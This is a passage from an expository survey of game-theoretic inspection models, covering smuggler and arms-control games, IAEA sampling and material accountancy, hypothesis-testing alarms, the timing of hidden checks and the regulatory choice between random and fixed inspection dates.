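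Sometimes the inspectee can choose how to divide a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a 2011 model by Hohzaki in which a smuggler may split a cargo over several nights, but capture ends the game and brings a fixed penalty. If the chance of capture does not depend on the size of the load, the smuggler should carry either all of the cargo or none of it on any given night, because a smaller load runs the same risk of the same penalty for less gain.

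### When play continues after a catch

In arms control, a proven violation may end the agreement, but a smuggler may pay a fine and try again the following week. Minoru Sakaguchi studied games in which play continues after the inspector catches a violation.

In a model from 1977, the inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, and the smuggler must make exactly k attempts, gaining 1 for each success and losing 1 for each attempt that is caught. The solution is much simpler than Dresher's. In each period, the inspector inspects with probability m/n and the smuggler makes an attempt with probability k/n, where n, m and k are the periods, inspections and attempts that remain. The smuggler's expected payoff is k(1 − 2m/n). Each player could do just as well by drawing a random schedule at the start and ignoring what happens afterwards.

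Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *Games with Finite Resources*, trace this to a theorem David Gale proved in 1957. Each player has N cards and plays each once over N rounds, and a table gives the payoff for every pair of cards. Gale showed that both players should play their cards in random order. Against an opponent who does this, in each round, every card a player has left leads to the same expected total, so the player gains nothing by remembering what the opponent has played. In Sakaguchi's game, the inspector's cards are m inspections and n − m blanks, and the smuggler's are k attempts and n − k blanks.

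The theorem also helps when inspectors have different kinds of resources. Suppose a smuggler must make one trip in twelve nights, and the customs service has two patrol boats. One can go out on two nights and detects a smuggler 40% of the time, and the other can go out on three nights and detects one 50% of the time. If their chances are independent, the two boats together would detect a smuggler 70% of the time, which is less than the sum of their separate chances, so they should go out on different nights. The customs service then assigns the five patrols to random nights and catches the smuggler with probability (0.8 + 1.5)/12, or 19%. If the boats went out together on two nights, the probability would be 16%. Others had solved games with two and three boats by long recursive calculations, and Ferguson and Melolidakis obtained the same values in a few lines.

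Gale's theorem requires each player to use every card. Dresher's game is harder because an inspectee who is free to comply can finish with a violation unused. In the three-period example, an inspectee who must violate once earns 1/3, even though it sees the inspections. One who may also comply earns 1/2, so seeing the inspections helps here only if the inspectee can choose not to violate.

In 1994 Sakaguchi let the smuggler make up to k attempts without requiring any. In the published solution, the inspector uses the same probabilities as in Dresher's game for every k, and the smuggler's payoff is k times its payoff with a single attempt. Ferguson and Melolidakis noticed that Sakaguchi had not specified what happens when the smuggler has as many attempts remaining as there are periods. The published solution corresponds to only one way of specifying this case. They prefer a rule under which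 the smuggler gets the payoff for complying each time it forgoes an attempt.

Their rule removes the independence that makes von Stengel's result so useful, so the inspector would have to know how many attempts the smuggler had left. With three periods, one inspection, and a loss from each catch equal to the gain from each success, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4 if the smuggler has one attempt, 5/17 if it has two, and 1/2 if it has three.

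In Ferguson and Melolidakis's example of a game where the violator can attempt a violation in every period, a company must dispose of one truckload of toxic waste each day. Legal disposal of a load costs q, between 0 and 1. Dumping it in the river costs 1 if the inspector is watching that day and nothing otherwise. While the inspector has inspections left, but fewer than the days remaining, it should watch each day with probability q. With 20 days, one inspection and q = 1/2, the inspector should use it on the first day half the time.

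They remark that this runs against the usual maxim that a threat is more powerful than its execution. Unlike in Dresher's game, the company gains nothing by waiting, because it must pay to dispose legally of every load it does not dump. The inspector only has to make dumping as expensive as legal disposal on that day, and a probability q of losing 1 is enough. Saving the inspection could not achieve much more. One inspection catches one load, so a company that dumps every load loses at most 1 in total, and the inspector's plan already costs the company almost exactly 1.

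Avenhaus and Krieger warn that small changes in the rules of these games can lead to completely different strategies. As far as they know, none of the models with several violations came from a real inspection problem. An agency that wanted to use one would therefore have to check the model's rules carefully, starting with what happens after inspectors catch a violation.

### Announcing the schedule

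Maschler was the first to give Dresher's game payoffs in which both players prefer compliance to a caught violation, and von Stengel extended them to several violations. Suppose the inspectee loses b times a violation's reward if it is caught, and the inspector loses a times that reward, where a is between 0 and 1. If the violation is not caught, the inspector loses the full reward.

If the inspector does not commit to a schedule, it uses the same inspection probabilities as in the zero-sum game, and only the inspectee's probabilities change. The inspector's expected payoff is −t/ŝ, where ŝ is the sum s with −a in place of b. With three periods, one inspection, a = 0.5 and b = 1, ŝ is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the inspector's payoff is −2/2.5 = −0.8. The inspectee earns 1/2, as in the zero-sum game. Von Stengel proves that every equilibrium gives these payoffs.

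Now suppose the inspector can commit to its probabilities through a public randomizing device. The argument for a single occasion then applies to each period in turn. The inspectee complies as long as inspections remain and violates as soon as they run out. The outcomes in the example are as follows:

| | No commitment | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Uncaught violation | 70% | 50% |
| Caught violation | 20% | 0% |
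| No violation | 10% | 50% |
| Inspector's expected payoff | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Inspectee's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The inspectee now violates only when the inspection falls in period 1 or 2, which it does half the time. The inspector never catches anyone, so the size of a no longer affects its payoff. With twelve months and three inspections, commitment improves the inspector's payoff from −0.87 to −0.55.

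Most of this benefit depends on commitment in every period. If the inspector in the three-period example could commit only to its inspection probability for period 1, the inspectee would comply in that period, but the inspector's payoff would improve only from −0.8 to −0.75.

Keeping such a commitment is harder than keeping to an announced rate on separate occasions. Suppose the device calls for an inspection in period 1. The inspector knows that the inspectee is complying, so the visit will find nothing. Inspecting would use up its only inspection and make a later violation certain, for a payoff of −1. If it skipped the visit, it would keep the inspection and could expect −1/3. Yet if it never inspected in period 1, the inspectee would violate then, so the inspector must be willing to use up its only inspection to deter early violations.

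### The cost of a budget that can run out

Under commitment, the chance that a single intended violation occurs is the chance that the inspections run out before the last period. The inspectee's expected gains in the twelve-month table are therefore also violation rates. With b = 1, the chance of a violation is 55% with three inspections a year, 18% with six, and about 1% with nine.

Von Stengel suggests that treaties set an overall frequency of inspections, which, unlike a fixed allowance, would never run out. With b = 1, a device that called for an inspection each month with probability 1/2 would deter violations in every month, whatever had happened before. It would require six inspections a year on average, with no upper limit. A fixed allowance of six lets through a violation 18% of the time.

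However, the number of inspections would then vary from year to year. The device would call for more than six in about 39% of years and for nine or more in about 7%. If the agency could not pay for the extra inspections, it would still have a limit, and an inspectee who knew the limit could wait until the agency reached it before committing a violation.

An open-ended frequency is also better only if the inspector can inspect often enough. Suppose it can make three inspections a year on average and announces a monthly probability of 1/4. A violation then earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, so the inspectee violates at once, and the inspector's expected payoff with a = 0.5 is about −0.88. With exactly three inspections and the weighted schedule, the same inspectee complies until the third visit, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.55. The fixed number works better here because the inspection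 probability rises with each month that passes without a visit. If there are no visits in the first nine months, the inspector can inspect in all three that remain, and the inspectee complies to the end.

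## Inspections that can miss violations or raise false alarms

Most of the models discussed so far assume that a check finds any violation it covers and never accuses an inspectee who has complied. Real inspectors often examine only a sample of what an inspectee has declared, and their instruments can both miss violations and raise false alarms.

### Checking a sample

Suppose an inspectee has declared the contents of 100 containers and has falsified 5 of the declarations. An inspector who opens 20 containers at random misses the violation only if all 20 come from the other 95. With N items, r of them falsified, and n checks, the probability of finding at least one falsified item is

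1 − C(N − r, n)/C(N, n),

where C(N, n) again counts the ways to choose n items out of N. In the example, this is 0.68.

The violator chooses r. Suppose each falsified item is worth 1 to the violator if the inspector finds none of them. If the inspector finds any, the violator gains nothing and pays a penalty. With 20 checks among 100 items, the violator's prospects are as follows:

| Items falsified | Chance of detection | Expected payoff, no penalty | Expected payoff, penalty 1 | Expected payoff, penalty 4 |
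|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.28 | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.52 | 1.03 | −0.44 |
| 4 | 60% | 1.61 | 1.02 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 68% | 1.60 | 0.92 | −1.13 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.67 |

A violator who risks no penalty falsifies four items, and one who risks a penalty of 1 falsifies three. At a penalty of 4, the violator gains nothing on average by falsifying one item and loses by falsifying more. With these payoffs, an inspector who makes it unprofitable to falsify one item also deters every larger violation, whatever the sample size.

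In arms control, the violator usually needs a fixed total and chooses how much to take from each item. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA gives this formula for the sample size:

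n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up. Here β is the acceptable probability of missing the violation, and D is the smallest number of items the violator would have to empty to obtain the significant quantity. The formula closely approximates the exact calculation.

The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a violator must empty four of them, and the inspector has to check 6, 16 or 44 containers to reach these probabilities. If false alarms do no harm, the deterrence threshold from the first section implies that a state is deterred only if its loss when caught is at least four times its gain at 20%, equal to its gain at 50%, or one-ninth of its gain at 90%.

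The violator could instead take 0.2 kg from each of 40 containers. A simple detector that shows only whether a container holds plutonium would miss this. But with 40 containers short, the same formula gives a 90% chance of detection from precise measurements of only six. The inspector can therefore use many cheap detector checks to find empty containers and a few expensive, precise measurements to find small shortfalls. The IAEA calls this nested sampling.

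To detect a violation, the inspector must choose a falsified item and the instrument must recognize it. If the inspector checks 16 containers from a stock in which four are empty, an instrument that recognizes an empty container 80% of the time lowers the detection probability from 50% to about 42%.

### When compliance pays

Instruments can also show a shortfall that does not exist. If each of 20 independent measurements has a 1% chance of this error, an honest inspectee has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

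Avenhaus and colleagues treat such inspections as an extension of hypothesis testing, the statistical method for deciding whether data are consistent with an assumption. The inspector chooses a test, a rule for raising an alarm based on noisy data. The test has a false-alarm probability α, the chance of an alarm when the inspectee has complied, and a miss probability β, the chance of no alarm when the inspectee has committed a violation. This is a game because the inspectee can manipulate the data to hide the violation.

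As in the first section, the inspectee gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. It now also loses h from a false alarm, perhaps because a factory has to close while inspectors measure everything again. A violation is worth dβ − b(1 − β) on average, and compliance is worth −hα. Avenhaus derives the condition under which compliance pays:

β < (b − hα)/(b + d).

When there are no false alarms (α = 0), this is the earlier deterrence threshold. False alarms make honesty less attractive, so the inspector needs a higher detection probability to deter violations.

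If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, an honest inspectee can produce any reading, however suspicious. The only test that never accuses an honest inspectee is then one that never raises an alarm. Its miss probability is 1, so the inspectee violates, knowing it will not be caught. An inspector can deter violations without any false alarms only if some evidence could not arise innocently, such as an undeclared factory.

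Take the running example with costly checks, in which the inspectee gains 4 from an undetected violation and loses 6 from a detected one. Let a false alarm cost each player 1. Suppose the violation shifts the inspector's reading by two standard deviations of the measurement error, and the inspector raises an alarm if the reading exceeds some threshold. A lower threshold means more false alarms and fewer misses:

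| False-alarm probability | Detection probability | Inspectee's payoff from violating | Inspectee's payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2.62 | −0.001 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| 1.2% | 40% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 5% | 64% | −2.39 | −0.05 |

A false-alarm rate of 1% is slightly too low to deter violations, but a rate just above 1.2% is enough. Raising the rate to 5% would only add false alarms.

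### Separating the test from the alarm rate

With a single reading, the inspector only has to choose a threshold. With many readings, the inspector also has to decide how to combine them, and the violator can spread the violation among them to make it look like ordinary error. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) solves this problem by dividing it into two games.

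In the inner game, the false-alarm probability is fixed and the violation is certain. The inspector chooses among all tests with at most that false-alarm probability, and the violator chooses how to spread the violation. Both care only about the detection probability, so the game is zero-sum and the other payoffs don't matter. The main tool is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that, for a given false-alarm probability, the test with the fewest misses raises an alarm when the data are sufficiently more likely under the violation than under compliance. In equilibrium, the inspector's test is the best reply to how the violator spreads the violation, and the violator cannot lower the detection probability by spreading it differently.

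Solving the inner game for every false-alarm probability α gives a curve of the lowest miss probabilities the inspector can guarantee. In the outer game, the inspector chooses a point on this curve and the inspectee chooses whether to violate. The game can be split this way because the false-alarm probability depends only on the test, not on how a violator would have spread the violation.

Without commitment, the inspector chooses the α that makes the inspectee indifferent, which is 1.2% in the example. The inspectee violates with a probability that makes this α the inspector's best choice. In the running example, where the inspector loses 10 from a missed violation and 3 from a detected one, this probability is also about 1.2%. A reading exactly at the alarm threshold then comes from a violator one time in eight. Raising the alarm reduces the inspector's loss by 7 in that one case and adds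 1 in each of the other seven, so the average loss is the same with or without the alarm.

Avenhaus and Zamir also consider an inspector who has uninformative data and can only raise alarms at random. In the example, this inspector would have to accuse 44% of honest inspectees, and violations would occur 12.5% of the time. Both rates are much lower in this example when the inspector has good data.

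Avenhaus shows that the inspector can benefit from committing to α, as with inspection rates. The inspector announces the α at which the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, and the inspectee complies. In the example, this cuts the inspector's expected loss from 0.095 to 0.012. Because the inspectee complies, every alarm is false, so the inspector is tempted to stop investigating alarms, just as it was tempted to skip visits.

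### Nuclear material accountancy

Inspectors use such tests to check whether a nuclear plant has lost any material. They choose an area and a period, add what entered the area to what was there at the start, and subtract what left. The result is the amount that should remain. The difference between this and the amount actually measured at the end is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory.

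For example, a plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg, ships 55 kg and measures 103 kg at the end has a MUF of 2 kg.

When a plant handles countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. When it handles powders and liquids, measurement error makes a nonzero MUF normal. The IAEA expects the standard deviation of this error to be about 1% of the material for plutonium reprocessing, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication and 0.2% for uranium enrichment. A fixed percentage of a larger amount is a larger error, while the amount needed for a weapon stays the same. The following table applies the best test, at a false-alarm probability of 1%, to a loss of 8 kg from a reprocessing plant:

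| Plutonium in the balance | Standard deviation of MUF | Probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kg | 1 kg | over 99.9% |
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 95% |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 37% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 1.3% |

In the last row, which is comparable to a year's plutonium at a large commercial plant, an alarm is hardly more likely after a theft than when nothing has been stolen. Better statistics cannot help much if the inspector has only this balance, because the test is already the most powerful one available. The inspector needs better measurements, smaller balances or other evidence, so the IAEA supplements accountancy with seals, cameras and other monitoring.

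The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability to a small value such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it must investigate. In the theory, the inspector instead chooses a value that deters the inspectee. The 400 kg plant has the same two-standard-deviation shift as the earlier example, where 1% was not quite enough to deter diversion. A real inspector cannot know a state's payoffs this precisely, and the IAEA describes deterrence as essentially non-quantifiable. The choice of 1% still affects deterrence, because lowering the false-alarm probability also makes diversion less likely to be detected.

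A violator can also choose where the loss will appear. In what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, the violator keeps accurate records and hopes that the loss looks like measurement error. The violator can instead leave the records unchanged, so that the plant's own balance shows no loss. This works unless inspectors measure the containers and compare the results with the declared amounts. Inspectors can guard against both methods by calculating a separate balance from their own measurements.

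### Testing each period or only the total

A plant closes its balance repeatedly, so a violator can take a little in each period. The inspector could test each balance separately or add them up and test the total once.

Suppose the plant measures its inventories with a standard deviation of 2 kg and its receipts and shipments exactly. If it overestimates the inventory between two periods by 1 kg, the first period's MUF is 1 kg too low and the second's is 1 kg too high. These errors cancel when the inspector adds the two MUFs, leaving only the errors in the first and last inventories.

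Suppose the violator wants 8 kg, and the inspector allows an overall false-alarm probability of 1%:

| Violator's plan | Detection, each period tested separately | Detection, total tested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg in each period | 24% | 69% |
| 8 kg in the first period | 60% | 69% |

Testing the total gives the same chance of detection however the violator divides the theft. An inspector who knew that the violator would take everything in the first period could design a test with an 83% chance of detection. The violator therefore splits the theft evenly, and no test does better against an even split than testing the total.

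Avenhaus and Zamir give the general solution for normally distributed errors. The violator takes an amount from each period in proportion to the covariance between that period's balance and the total, provided that none of these amounts is negative. The inspector tests only the total. They also prove that the inspector uses the same test in the solution of a two-period game that allows an alarm after the first period, if the timing of detection does not matter and a violator who has started must finish.

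Both assumptions are doubtful for a material that could become a weapon within weeks. An inspector who values early detection should also be ready to raise an alarm after the first period. If the violator can stop partway, it will do so after a high first balance and continue after a low one. The inspector should then require less evidence for an alarm in the second period if the first balance was high. Avenhaus and Zamir found the equations for this game too complex to solve algebraically and solved them numerically.

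In practice, the IAEA examines both the individual balances and their running total. It distinguishes abrupt diversion, which interim inspections can reveal, from protracted diversion in many small amounts, which evaluating the balances can reveal.

### Clock attacks on power grids

*An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (Provan and Zhu, 2026) applies similar methods to a threat to electricity grids. Sometimes a generator separates from the grid but stays in step with it, so operators can reconnect it at any moment. Instruments on the two sides of the open circuit breaker compare the timing of the alternating current, using clocks set by navigation satellites. An attacker who sends false satellite signals can slowly shift these clocks. On a 50 Hz grid, a 0.56-millisecond difference between the clocks makes the controller hold the generator 10 degrees out of step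 while reporting perfect alignment, and reconnecting it in that state can cause damage.

The defender, who is the inspector, audits the clocks against an independent time source at fixed intervals and chooses monitors to watch them between audits. The attacker knows the audit schedule and the monitors, and must create the dangerous disagreement before the next audit. The payoff is the strength of the evidence in the defender's records, which the defender tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this strength by indicating how easily two probability distributions can be told apart.

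Provan and Zhu prove that this evidence equals a measure of how unusual normal events would have to be, at a minimum, to produce the same records. Suppose the attacker shifts the clock on the grid side steadily and reaches the dangerous disagreement after 60 seconds. The instrument then reports a grid frequency that is 0.46 millihertz too low. The defender's normal uncertainty about the frequency is 0.24 millihertz, so a slightly slow grid would explain the records well. With a false-alarm probability of one in a thousand, even a test designed for this attack detects it at most about 12% of the time.

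The attacker's best strategy is to split the shift between the two clocks, much as a violator splits a theft between periods. If a shift on the generator side leaves three times as much evidence as an equal shift on the grid side, the attacker puts 75% of the shift on the grid side and 25% on the generator side. This leaves three-quarters as much evidence as shifting the grid-side clock alone.

The attacker's best pace depends on the monitors. If a local oscillator checks a satellite clock, a gradual attack looks like the oscillator running slightly slow, so the attacker benefits from moving slowly. If the defender has a trusted measurement of the grid's phase that does not use satellite time, no innocent event explains a disagreement with it. Every moment of disagreement then adds evidence, so the attacker should wait and make the whole shift just before the audit.

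The defender loses nothing by announcing its choice of monitors, because the game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. In a calculated example, a defender without extra monitors must audit the clocks about every 26 seconds to have an even chance of detecting any successful attack. With monitors, a rule that combines all their evidence allows audits to be 1.1 to 8.4 times as far apart as a rule that checks each monitor separately.

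These intervals come from a model rather than a working grid. The model also fixes the false-alarm probability and assumes that an attack will happen, so it covers the inner game but not deterrence. The even chance of detection assumes a test designed for the attack that occurs. Provan and Zhu leave the design of a single test that would detect every possible attack to future work. A defender who did not know the attacker's plan would need stronger evidence or more frequent audits to do as well.

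## Timing inspections so that violations are found early

In most of the games so far, the inspector either catches a violation or misses it. When a factory lets sewage run into a river, the harm also depends on how long this goes on. The IAEA's aim, in a 1972 document that Avenhaus and Krieger quote, is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus, Krieger and others model this with games in which the payoff is the detection delay, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. A check in these games can reveal an earlier violation, unlike in Dresher's game, where the inspector also spreads checks over time.

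### One hidden check

The game covers a period of length 1, such as a year. Both players know that a thorough inspection at the end will find any violation. Before then, the inspector can make one extra check at a time t. The violator starts a violation at a time s, and it continues until the inspector finds it. The violator cannot see whether the check has already happened. The delay before detection is t − s if the violation starts before the check and 1 − s if it starts after. The violator wants a long delay and the inspector a short one, so the game is zero-sum.

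If the inspector always checks at the midpoint of the year, the violator can start at the beginning of the year or just after the check, and the delay is half a year. A fixed check at any other time t is worse, because the violator can choose the longer of two delays, t years or 1 − t years. Choosing the date uniformly at random doesn't help either, because a violator who starts at once still waits half a year on average for the check.

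To do better, the inspector has to make the violator indifferent between starting times. Suppose the violator puts off the start from s to a moment later, s + ds. This normally shortens the delay by ds. But if the check falls in that brief interval, a violation that began at s ends almost at once, while one that begins just after the check lasts until the end of the year, which is 1 − s longer. If the check has probability density q(s) at that time, waiting gains q(s)(1 − s)ds on average and costs ds. The two are equal when

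q(t) = 1/(1 − t).

The probability that the inspection has happened by time t is then ln(1/(1 − t)), which reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the inspector never checks later than that. To draw a date, the inspector can pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and check at time 1 − e^(−u).

Every starting time from 0 to 0.63 now gives an expected delay of 1/e, or about 0.37. A violator who starts at 0 waits until the check, whose average date is 0.37. One who starts at 0.3 has a 36% chance of having missed the check, in which case the delay is the remaining 0.7 of the year. Otherwise the delay averages 0.18, so the overall average is again 0.37. One who starts at 0.63 has missed the check and has 0.37 of the year left. Starting after 0.63 gives a shorter delay. Over twelve months, the random date cuts the delay from 6 months to 4.4.

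The violator's matching strategy is to start at time 0 with probability 1/e and to spread the remaining probability over start times s between 0 and 0.63 with density 1/(e(1 − s)²). The probability that it has started by time t is then 1/(e(1 − t)). If the inspector moves the check slightly later, any violation already under way lasts longer, but the check also catches violations that start in the extra moment. These effects cancel at every time up to 0.63, so the inspector cannot reduce the expected delay below 1/e, which is therefore the value of the game. The violator must sometimes start at time 0, because otherwise a very early check would find nothing and the inspector would never make one.

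These strategies assume that a violation is certain, but the delay before it is found also determines whether an inspectee is deterred. Suppose the inspectee gains a fixed amount for each month of violation and pays a penalty when caught. Avenhaus and Krieger show that it complies if the penalty exceeds its gains over the expected delay. If the penalty is worth five months of gains, the random date deters it because the expected delay is 4.4 months, but a check at the midpoint does not, because the delay can reach six months. If the penalty is worth more than six months of gains, the midpoint check deters it even if the inspector publishes the date.

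### Checks that miss violations or reveal themselves

If the check misses a violation half the time, the best hidden check gives an expected delay of 7.3 months. The inspector makes it within the first 4.7 months, compared with the first 7.6 for a perfect check. The inspector checks earlier because a missed violation runs until the end of the year, which gives the violator more reason to start early. The best fixed date is the end of month 4, which gives an expected delay of 8 months, so choosing a random date helps less than it does with a perfect check.

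False alarms cause a different problem, which Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) analyzed for a single check in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*. Their violator notices the check only if it raises an alarm. After a false alarm, the violator knows the check is over and does best to start the violation immediately. If the check never misses a violation but raises a false alarm 10% of the time, the expected delay rises only from 4.4 to 4.5 months. At 50%, it is 5 months. If every check of a complying inspectee raised an alarm, the violator would always learn when the check had happened, and the delay would be 6 months, as with a fixed date.

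In this model, a false alarm provides information but causes no loss to either player. Avenhaus and Krieger consider this unrealistic. The objection matters less when an alarm is cheap to resolve, as with a water sample that a laboratory can test again.

### From failing machines to several hidden checks

Early work on this problem dealt with machines. Derman (1961) studied a unit that may fail at an unknown time, with costs that grow until someone notices the failure. The distribution of failure times was also unknown, so Derman looked for an inspection schedule that would limit the expected cost in the worst case. Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, recast the problem as a game against an inspectee and solved it for any number of checks. The same schedule therefore protects against both a machine that fails at the worst possible time and a person who chooses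 that time to commit a violation.

With several checks, the inspector still needs only one random number u. For two checks in a year, the times are

first check: 1 − e^(−u)(e − 1 + u)/(e − 1)

second check: 1 − e^(−u)/(e − 1).

The checks fall 0.5 and 5.7 months into the year if u is 0.1, and 4.6 and 9.2 months in if u is 0.9. The first check always comes in the first 5 months and the second between 5 and 9.4 months. Because the dates move together, the gap between them stays between 4.4 and 5.3 months. If the inspector drew the two dates independently from their ranges, they could fall close together and leave a long stretch without a check.

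For larger numbers of checks, each function in the solution comes from the one before through a differential equation. With k checks, the expected delay quickly approaches 1/(2k + 2/3) of the period. With fixed, evenly spaced checks, a violator who knows the dates can get 1/(k + 1). Over twelve months, the expected delays are:

| Checks before the final inspection | Fixed, evenly spaced dates | Best hidden dates |
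|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.0 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3.0 months | 1.8 months |
| 11 | 1.0 month | 0.5 months |

With many checks, hiding the dates cuts the detection delay almost in half. A violator who knows the dates starts just after a check and goes undetected for the whole gap until the next one, while a violator who doesn't know them starts, on average, about halfway through a gap.

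Diamond also gave a method for computing schedules when the loss is not proportional to the delay, for example when pollution does little damage for a month and then kills a lake. Avenhaus and Krieger note that exact dates may be hard to arrange and suggest using the nearest feasible ones.

### When the violator sees each check

An inspector who visits a plant in person cannot hide the visit, so the operator can wait for it and then start a violation. With one check at time t, a violator who starts at time 0 gets a detection delay of t, and one who waits for the check gets 1 − t. Choosing between these plans by coin toss gives an average delay of 0.5 for any t. The inspector can hold the delay to 0.5 by checking at the midpoint, so the value of the game is 0.5, and the inspector loses nothing by announcing the date. With k perfect checks, the best schedule is evenly spaced and the value is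 1/(k + 1).

Avenhaus and Krieger say that the inspector would gain nothing by drawing the date at random with the same average, though they acknowledge that practitioners are often uneasy about a predictable schedule and feel that randomizing must help. In their model of visible checks, the violator can start only at the beginning of the year or right after a check. If it can start at any time, a random date may do harm. Suppose the inspector checks at the end of month 1 or the end of month 11, with equal probability. The violator waits until the end of month 1 and then starts whether or not the check has come. If it has, the violator has 11 months until the end of the year. If it has not, the violator has 10 months until the check. The average delay before detection is 10.5 months, compared with 6 months for a fixed check at the end of month 6.

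Even spacing is no longer best when checks can miss violations. With two checks a year that each miss a violation half the time, the inspector should check at the end of months 3 and 6. A violation that starts at the beginning of the year then lasts 3 months with probability 1/2, 6 months with probability 1/4, and 12 months with probability 1/4, for an average of 6 months. A violation that starts right after either check also lasts 6 months on average. With evenly spaced checks at the end of months 4 and 8, a violation that starts at the beginning of the year would last 7 months on average. Early checks are more useful because later checks can catch violations that the early ones miss.

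In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty added false alarms that harm the inspectee. An inspectee who waits until after a check to start a violation risks a false alarm first, so starting at once becomes relatively more attractive and the inspector checks earlier. If a check always detects a violation but has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and an alarm harms the inspectee as much as four months of violation would benefit it, the single check moves from 6 months to 5.8 months.

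### Random inspections when effort must continue

In the games above, the inspector has a fixed number of checks and the violator decides when to start one lasting violation. Many regulators instead pay for every visit and want the inspectee to make an effort every day. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, studies this problem in American nursing homes, where inspections are usually unannounced but follow a fairly predictable schedule. Homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and patient survival follows the same pattern.

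Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, ask when a regulator should prefer random inspection dates. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random over time, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. Each inspection costs the regulator a fixed amount and publicly reveals the firm's current quality. The regulator commits to a rule for timing inspections that must make full effort worthwhile for the firm at every moment.

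Effort today benefits the firm only if the next inspection comes before the quality it produced has changed again. Let T be the time until the next inspection, r the firm's discount rate, and λ the rate at which quality changes. Varas and colleagues show that full effort is worthwhile if and only if the expected value of e^(−(r + λ)T) is always at least k(r + λ)/λ, where k is the cost of effort.

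Suppose that r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5. With fixed dates, inspections can be at most 8.3 months apart, because the firm's incentive to comply is weakest right after an inspection. With random inspections that are equally likely at every moment, an average of one a year is enough. Fixed dates require 44% more inspections because they give the firm more incentive than it needs for most of the cycle, while random inspections always give it just enough.

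A constant inspection rate is the best policy when the regulator cares only about effort. But if the regulator discounts future inspection costs at a rate above r + λ, fixed inspection dates cost less because they delay the expense.

Regulators may also want the information that inspections provide. A school authority, for example, can use it to direct pupils to better schools. Right after an inspection the authority knows the school's quality, so another visit would teach it little. If inspections aren't needed to motivate effort, the best policy is to inspect on fixed dates, when enough uncertainty has built up to justify the cost.

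When both purposes matter, the optimal policy is either a fixed date or a quiet period followed by random inspections. In the example above, the regulator might leave a firm alone for three months, then inspect it with probability 28%, and after that inspect at random at a constant rate averaging once a year. An agency with many firms can do this with two lists. It puts each newly inspected firm on the first list and leaves it alone until the quiet period ends. It then either inspects the firm or moves it to the second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

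Fixed dates are best when inspections are cheap, because the inspections the regulator makes for its own information are then frequent enough to keep the firm working. Random dates become necessary when inspections are expensive enough or effort is burdensome enough for the firm. The quiet period can also depend on the last result. Varas and colleagues give the example of British schools, where since 2009 inspectors have visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five. Their model can produce this pattern if information is more valuable when a school is doing badly.

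### When a check can see the past

In that model, an inspection shows current quality, and a firm that slacked can recover before the next visit. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle assume instead that slacking can leave permanent evidence. In their simplest case, an inspection always reveals whether the inspectee has ever slacked, and the inspector ends the project if they have. This removes the general advantage of random dates, because each inspection covers everything since the last one. If nothing else affects how long the project lasts, fixed and random dates cost the same.

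The choice between fixed and random inspection dates then depends on whether the inspectee's work shortens or lengthens the project. Work can bring a breakthrough, which ends the project successfully, and slacking can cause a breakdown, which ends it badly. Fixed dates are optimal if work speeds up breakthroughs by more than it delays breakdowns. Random inspections at a constant rate are optimal if the reverse is true.

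Suppose a researcher earns the same salary whether or not they work, and working produces a breakthrough at a rate of 40% a year. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the inspector can visit every 2.2 years on fixed dates, or at random every 2.5 years on average. The fixed dates are closer together but cost less, with an expected discounted cost of 0.49 of one inspection, against 0.80 for the random ones. A researcher who works will often finish before the fixed date, so the inspector doesn't have to visit, while one who slacks will still be there to inspect. Random dates place some inspections early, when few researchers have finished, so the inspector nearly always has to pay for them.

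Suppose a guard at a dangerous plant will cause an accident at a rate of 40% a year by slacking, and gains ten times as much per year from slacking as from working. The inspector should then visit at random, every two years on average, at an expected discounted cost of 5 inspections. The cheapest fixed schedule has a visit every 1.4 years and costs 6.7 inspections. Early inspections deter best, because an accident may end a slacking guard's job before a later inspection happens. But if all the inspections came early, a guard who had not been inspected in the first months could safely slack. Random inspections at a constant rate avoid this.

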